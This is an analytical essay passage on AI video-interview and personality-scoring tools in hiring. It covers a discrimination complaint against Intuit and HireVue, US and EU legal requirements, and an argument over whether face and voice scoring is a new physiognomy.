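The ACLU's complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked each tax season since late 2019 for Intuit, the financial software company, and had earned a bonus every year. According to the ACLU, Intuit's software for measuring how closely staff followed their scripts had already misrecognized her speech and wrongly flagged her as departing from hers. Intuit moved her from telephone calls to text chat.

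In 2023 D.K. warned Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. When she applied for promotion to seasonal manager the next year, Intuit required her to take one of these interviews. She asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her to switch on the subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions for about a dozen video questions. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. A later email advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

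The ACLU and three other organisations took the case to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in March 2025. They allege that Intuit denied her a reasonable accommodation and that HireVue's speech recognition probably lowered her score. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint is mistaken because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations meritless and said it accommodates all candidates.

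If Friedman's reply is correct, the claim about scoring would fail, but the claim about captions would not, because it does not depend on AI. The complaint offers only indirect evidence that software scored the interview: the feedback email's generic wording and the sender's address. The studies it cites tested other companies' speech recognition, not HireVue's. Public Justice, one of the groups representing her, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and neither agency seems to have announced a decision.

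The ACLU (2026) has since asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test asks candidates to interpret pictures of faces rather than analyzing their own. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. If so, it would probably count as a medical examination, which federal and California law forbid before a conditional job offer. A similar argument might apply to voice software, since pauses and roughness in a voice can reveal illness, but a vendor could reply that its program reports only a personality trait.

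### What American laws require

The main laws make quite different demands on an employer.

| Law | Main demand | Must the inference be valid? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination law | No unjustified exclusion of protected groups, and accommodation of disability | Only once the tool screens people out |
| New York City audit law | Bias audit and notice | No |
| Illinois video-interview law | Notice, explanation and consent | No |
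| Illinois biometric law | Written notice and consent | No |
| Massachusetts lie-detector law | No lie detectors, and a notice saying so | No, the ban covers good and bad detectors |
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | No such systems | No, the ban covers accurate systems too |
| EU high-risk rules | Accuracy, risk management and human oversight | Partly |

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race and sex, among other characteristics, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. If a test disproportionately excludes a protected group, or screens out a disabled person, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This is the closest American law comes to requiring validity, so an employer may never have to justify a worthless test that rejects every group at the same rate. The disability act also requires a test to reflect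 an applicant's skills rather than an impairment, and the ACLU relies on this requirement in D.K.'s case.

Lawyers quoted by HR Dive say employers remain liable even when an outside vendor built the tool. Employers now have less official help, because the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination after President Trump took office in 2025. Trump also told federal agencies that year to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, but applicants can still sue.

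New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that scores above the median and divides it by the share in the highest-scoring group. The city sets no minimum for this ratio and does not require auditors to examine disability. Random scores would usually produce ratios close to 1, because the ratio measures differences between groups and not whether the scores predict job performance.

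The ratio can also miss a real disadvantage, because it depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. In the ChaLearn labels, 54% of white people and 44% of Black people had above-average interview scores. That is a ratio of 0.81, which just passes the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American regulators have long used. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, these percentages imply averages about 0.25 standard deviations apart. An employer who set the cut-off so that 10% of white applicants passed would then pass about 6.3% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.63, which fails the rule.

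Illinois has regulated AI analysis of recorded interviews since 2020. Before the interview, an employer must tell applicants that it will use AI, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain their consent. Applicants can have their videos deleted within 30 days of asking. An employer that relies only on the AI to choose who gets an in-person interview must also report the race and ethnicity of those it accepts and rejects. None of these duties requires the employer to show that the AI measures those characteristics accurately. Since January 2026, a separate Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

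The older Illinois biometric law, from 2008, requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so companies take the law seriously. Tracking points around the mouth to measure a smile looks like scanning face geometry, but courts have disagreed about whether the law covers scans that cannot identify anyone. Measuring pitch and pauses is less likely to count as taking a voiceprint. A signed release is not evidence that the resulting score is meaningful.

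### Is a video interview a lie detector?

Massachusetts bans employers from using lie detectors on applicants. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* explains that the ban covers polygraphs and any other device or written examination used to detect deception, verify truthfulness or give an opinion about an applicant's honesty. Job applications must also include a notice of the ban.

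Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply-chain job in January 2021 and took a HireVue interview that included a question about integrity. He later sued, alleging that CVS had in effect given him a lie-detector test without the required notice. According to HR Dive, he alleged that HireVue had analysed the recording with facial-tracking technology from Affectiva, a company known for emotion recognition. HireVue said it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments by then, so at trial the court might have had to decide which version Baker took.

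In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris let Baker's claim about the missing notice go ahead. She reasoned that the notice "would have primed him to view the interview more critically" (quoted by the law firm ArentFox Schiff). The case settled that July, so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that Baker's lawyers soon filed two similar suits against other retailers. Employers have reason to settle, since damages start at $500 per violation, according to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice*. However, JPMorgan won a later case over its HireVue interviews.

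The name of a trait could matter a great deal under this law. HEXACO includes honesty-humility, which Zhang and colleagues' programs estimated from recorded answers. An employer that used such a score would be obtaining an opinion about the applicant's honesty, which is close to the wording of the ban. An employer that used the same software to score only extraversion would face much less legal risk, even if both scores were equally inaccurate.

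### Is agreeableness an emotion?

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban protects job candidates as well as employees. It covers inferences from biometric data such as facial expressions, posture and voice, but not from written text. Software may record that a candidate is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. A vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude".

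Suppose a tool reports a candidate's agreeableness but no emotions. The Commission's examples of emotions, such as happiness, anger and embarrassment, are mostly passing states, whereas agreeableness is a lasting tendency. The Act also refers to personality traits by name elsewhere. According to the law firm Freshfields, it bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Legislators could have used the same words to ban trait scores in hiring.

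However, the European Commission wants "emotions" interpreted broadly, and some tools may infer a personality trait from an emotion. If a program classifies a candidate as happy in most frames and raises her agreeableness score for it, it has inferred an emotion, even if the recruiter never sees that step. A network that computes a trait score directly from pixels has no such step. Neuroticism is harder to separate from emotion than agreeableness is, because a tendency to worry is a tendency to feel a particular emotion. Using the "positive emotion" scores that Singhania and colleagues produced from faces and voices would almost certainly be illegal in European hiring.

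The Commission does not mention personality in its discussion of the ban, so it remains unclear whether the ban covers direct trait scoring. The more natural reading is that it does not. That would be odd, because a vendor could then make its product lawful by no longer inferring emotion while keeping the larger claim about character. The guidelines also permit employers to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach human resources staff or affect promotion. This leaves some room for coaching products, the market Retorio has moved into.

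A tool outside the ban still falls under the rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), evaluating candidates includes any assessment of their suitability, merit or potential that appreciably influences the decision. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules by saying that a recruiter makes the final choice. The rules cover both agreeableness scores from faces and competency scores from transcripts.

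The emotion ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The high-risk rules for hiring were due in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. Until then, a vendor can sell agreeableness scores in Europe without meeting those rules, though data-protection and equality law still apply.

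Once the rules apply, vendors will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, disclose it and check their data for bias. But accuracy is hard to define for a personality score. A vendor could report how closely its scores match viewers' ratings and call that accuracy, without comparing the scores with anything outside the video. Technical standards might specify which comparison to use, but by October 2026 European standards bodies had published only one of those planned for high-risk systems, and it dealt with quality management.

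## Are these tools a new physiognomy?

Critics often call face and voice scoring physiognomy, which implies both that the inference is false and that using it would be wrong. These claims need separate arguments. The European ban on inferring emotions at work covers accurate software too, which suggests that error is not the only objection to such tools.

### The charge

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) use the title phrase for software that infers or ranks people's character, capabilities or future success from "their physical or behavioral characteristics". They compare current hiring tools with the advice of Lorenzo Fowler, an American phrenologist who told audiences in the 1870s how to choose a servant by head shape. One company they cite claimed to know how "adventurous" or "cultured" candidates were from thirty seconds of their faces and voices.

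In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) call the research behind such products "ML-laundered junk science", because machine learning makes an old, discredited inference look objective, as if the computer had found the pattern without anybody's theory or prejudice. The Skeptic's *Machine learning without critical thinking only encourages tech pseudoscience* (2026) repeats their case and blames researchers who ask how to make a tool faster and cheaper before asking what it is suited to.

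Drage and Mackereth studied the marketing of Retorio, myInterview and HireVue, but did not test their software. They searched the companies' websites and white papers for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and analysed what the companies promised. In their view, the observer gives a face its character rather than finding one already expressed there.

Put together, the charge has three premises and a conclusion:

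1. The tools infer inner character from outward appearance.
2. Nobody has a tested account of what causes the link.
3. The studies that report a link do not rule out other explanations.
4. The tools therefore repeat the error of physiognomy with better instruments.

### Behaviour and bone structure

A vendor can reply that an interview records behaviour, whereas physiognomists read bones. Lavater and Lichtenberg both drew a similar line.

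Stark and Hutson define physiognomy broadly enough to include the voice, gait, heart rate and related patterns of behaviour. This definition has some historical support, since physiognomists in nineteenth-century Britain also read clothing and gestures. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, take a similar view of a program that rated trustworthiness from facial action units. They argue that even if the program only reproduced people's impressions, it made a human bias systematic.

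Stark and Hutson expect criticism for lumping harmless technologies together with harmful ones. They accept it and reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles. They even call simple face detection a crude physiognomic judgement, so the term would cover a camera finding a face to focus on. But a definition this broad cannot explain what is wrong with scoring a face for diligence. Four possible products show when the definition is useful.

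| Score | What it depends on | Fixed features of the body? | Covered by Stark and Hutson's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness from a photograph | Face shape, expression, glasses, lighting | Partly | Yes |
| Extraversion from a count of smiles | Facial movement | No | Yes |
| Dominance from average pitch | Vocal folds, manner of speaking | Partly | Yes |
| Conscientiousness from a transcript | Words | No | Unclear |

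Scoring personality from a photograph is the clearest case of a new physiognomy. A commentary from McGill University describes an app that told a user his square jawline meant he commits for the long term, which is physiognomy in Lavater's sense. Kachur and colleagues' network is harder to classify, because nobody knows how much it relies on facial features such as the jaw and how much on the choice of picture. But a vendor who says the face itself shows the trait is making the same claim as the physiognomists.

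Average pitch depends largely on the size of the vocal folds, which speakers cannot choose, so scoring pitch resembles scoring the shape of a jaw. Counting smiles extends pathognomy, the reading of passing emotions from expressions, to a lasting trait. Its main weakness is that one interview is a small sample of behaviour.

The broad definition doesn't work well for transcripts. Its main wording covers them because speaking is behaviour, but Stark and Hutson's explanation seems to limit behaviour to patterns connected with the body, which would exclude them. If transcripts count as physiognomy, so does an exam essay marked by computer, and the word no longer identifies what people dislike about face reading. The narrower meaning is more useful because it covers scores based on face shape and average pitch, and leaves smile counts and transcripts to be judged on their own evidence.

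### Prediction without a known cause

Galen complained that physiognomists would call a man with a hairy chest hot-tempered without giving a cause. Lichtenberg made the same point by jokingly asking whether a man would start to enjoy other people's misfortunes if someone pressed his nose flat, since a flat nose was supposed to be a sign of that trait. Goldenfein (2019) observes in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* that no physiognomic theory has won general acceptance, yet the experiments continue. Researchers have proposed genes, hormones and the way other people treat someone as causes, but nobody has shown that any of these links appearance to personality strongly enough to explain the published results.

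The best objection is that a prediction can be useful before anyone understands it. Sublime (2024) accepts this in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, even though the paper attacks the whole field. Diagnostic software does not model diseases as the causes of symptoms, but it can sometimes use combinations of symptoms that a doctor would not have considered.

Weather forecasting is an even better example, and Lichtenberg used it himself. He noted that astronomers could predict eclipses years ahead, but nobody could say whether the sun would shine in two days. Since a human life is far more complicated than the weather, he thought there was little hope of reading character from a face. Forecasters have since become good at predicting the weather several days ahead. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on past weather rather than programmed with the laws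 of physics, beat a leading conventional forecast on most measures.

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) replies that machine learning always depends on some theory. GraphCast fits this argument, because physical models helped produce the weather records it learned from. However, the reply shows only that machine learning depends on theory at some point, not that users need to know the cause of what they are predicting.

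GraphCast is trustworthy because anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather a few days later, whatever it predicted. An employer has to wait months to find out how the people it hired have done, and never finds out how those it rejected would have done. A hiring score that works for no known reason therefore needs an unusually good record of predicting outcomes, and few vendors have published one. Even a score with a good record may stop working, and nobody can tell when that will happen without knowing why it worked.

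Andrews and colleagues also argue that acting on a prediction amounts to accepting a causal interpretation of it. This goes too far, since a shopkeeper can order umbrellas based on a forecast without any view about what causes rain. But the criticism is fair when a vendor calls a score "conscientiousness", because the vendor is then making a causal claim.

### Real patterns with other explanations

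Kachur and colleagues' network did better than chance on new people, so Stark and Hutson's claim that such systems are "no better at prediction than random number generators" is false if taken literally. Andrews and colleagues are more careful, accepting that the programs find real patterns that carry over to new data but disputing what the patterns mean. They criticize Kachur and colleagues for treating accuracy as evidence that personality is related to facial appearance, and for suggesting a biological basis, when many other things could have produced the same accuracy.

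Defenders can answer that researchers are learning to remove such confounds. In 2024 Michal Kosinski and colleagues tried to predict students' political leanings from photographs taken under much stricter conditions, with controls for grooming, expression and posture. The predictions correlated with the students' politics at 0.22, enough to place someone on the correct side of the political middle 57% of the time.

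Andrews and colleagues suspect that the students' heads were not quite level. The network relied on the eyebrows, nostrils, lips and edge of the jaw, which are the places that change most in a picture when the head tilts. Suppose the tip of the nose is a height H above the bottom of the chin and a distance D further forward. If the head tips forward by an angle θ, the height between them in the picture becomes

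H cos θ − D sin θ.

If H is 75 millimetres, D is 25 millimetres and the tilt is five degrees, the lower face looks about 2.5 millimetres (3%) shorter. Liberals in the study had lower noses and smaller chins on average, and a slight forward tilt would produce the same differences.

This explanation is plausible, but Andrews and colleagues have not tested it. Researchers could measure the tilt in each picture, correct for it and see how much of the 0.22 remained. Andrews and colleagues recommend using a bite bar to hold the jaw still, but add that most possible confounds would remain. This asks for more than any study of existing faces could provide. It would be fairer to ask researchers to rule out the likely explanations, such as tilt, age and class, before saying that a face reveals a trait.

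Some research aimed at hiring falls far short of this demand. Andrews and colleagues describe a lie detector for remote job interviews whose developers reported high accuracy after testing it on four people.

### Interviewers judge faces too

Human interviewers also draw conclusions from faces, often with great confidence. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* reports that people who think more intuitively believe more in physiognomy and are more confident in their impressions of faces. If the software replaces an interviewer who relies on intuition, it may do no additional harm.

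Stark and Hutson reply that phrenologists also presented themselves as reformers. In 1852 the American newspaper editor Horace Greeley argued that railways would have fewer accidents if they chose their trainmen by phrenology. The parallel is a good reason to distrust promises of fairer hiring, but it does not show that a particular program is worse than a particular interviewer.

Employers can instead ask everyone the same questions and score the answers, either by hand or from a transcript. Neither method has to use the face. Some small firms, though, will in practice choose between an informal chat and a cheap subscription to one of these tools, and nobody seems to have compared those two directly.

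Drage and Mackereth argue that hiring software also changes the people it assesses. The employer specifies an ideal candidate, the software checks for matching behaviour, and applicants learn to supply it, sometimes with coaching from their universities. The tool therefore helps produce the behaviour it reports. Ordinary interviews also reward rehearsed behaviour, but a program used by many firms could spread one standard much further.

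Drage and Mackereth go too far in denying that the software reads qualities candidates already have. They base this partly on the physicist Karen Barad's work on quantum experiments, in which the measuring apparatus affects what is observed, but such experiments are a weak guide to what happens in a webcam interview. People's ratings of their own personality agree moderately with their friends' ratings without any camera, so there is something to measure.

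### What would make it a pseudoscience

Stark and Hutson think this research shares five features with phrenology. Practitioners of both, they say, treat their own labels as real things inside people, add elaborate detail, look for confirming evidence, rely on popular beliefs and promise social benefits. Several of these features fit the vendors well. But the list comes from the legal scholar Pierre Schlag, who used it to compare phrenology with American law. Such features help explain why people keep believing in a field, but they cannot show that its claims about the world are false.

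Andrews and colleagues suggest a more useful criterion, measurement validity, which requires evidence that a measure captures what it is named for. They complain that none of the studies they criticise establishes it. Researchers who meet this standard say what they are measuring, compare their measurements with independent evidence and try to rule out other explanations. They should also give up claims that fail these tests.

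By these criteria, the subject itself is not a pseudoscience. Stern and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and Hickman and colleagues published results that were unfavorable to their own formulas. A vendor who sells conscientiousness scores based on tone of voice, and publishes no comparison of them with anything outside the recording, is much more like Katherine Blackford.

### If the inference were true

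Andrews and colleagues trace the harm to mistakes, writing that "wrong theories generate wrong interventions." Much of their objection would therefore no longer apply if a scan of the jaw measured conscientiousness as well as a good questionnaire does, and equally well in every ethnic group.

Stark and Hutson would still object. They call the practice unjust in principle and say that neither better data nor human oversight could fix it, just as supervision could not have justified measuring skulls with callipers. But they also say that reliable judgements of this kind are impossible, and they say little about why the practice would be unjust if such judgements were possible. Their proposed law has the same gap. They want legislators to declare such software "unfair and deceptive" in itself, but an accurate score, honestly described, would not be deceptive, so the case against it would have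 to rest on unfairness alone.

Judging applicants by the shape of their jaws may seem unfair both because no office job requires a particular jaw and because people don't choose their jaws. Lack of choice isn't enough by itself to make a criterion unfair. Genes also account for part of people's conscientiousness, and few people object to employers preferring conscientious workers. Airlines likewise test pilots' eyesight, because pilots need to see.

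A second reason is that the scan would be a form of statistical discrimination: treating a person according to the average of people who share some characteristic. Suppose the scan correlated with conscientiousness at 0.6. Among people whose scan scores were one standard deviation below average, 23% would still be more conscientious than most people, but the employer would mark them down because others with the same score tend to be less conscientious.

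These tools differ from a questionnaire with the same correlation in how their evidence depends on the candidate's conduct, although, as a defender can correctly point out, both would misjudge just as many people. If a candidate had been more careful in her last job, her references and her honest answers about her work would have been different, but her jaw would have been the same. She can also dispute a reference by describing what happened, but she can only answer a jaw measurement by saying it is wrong about her. This is a good reason to prefer evidence of conduct where an employer can get it, though it is less decisive where such evidence is poor and a bad appointment would be dangerous.

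Another objection is that inferring personality from facial structure reduces a candidate's autonomy. She can choose what to say about herself in an interview, but not what an employer infers from her bones. An employer who, like Lavater, distrusts anything people can rehearse would see this as an advantage. Asking for consent helps little if refusing means losing the chance of a job. The objection is weaker against tools that count smiles, since people have some control over their smiles, and weakest against tools that analyse a transcript.

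Each of these reasons can be outweighed. An employer who gave up an accurate scan would make some worse appointments, and some diligent people with unimpressive CVs would miss out on jobs they would have got with it. People who think the only purpose of hiring is to pick the best performers will accept the scan, while others will want candidates to have a say in how employers judge them, even if some appointments turn out worse.
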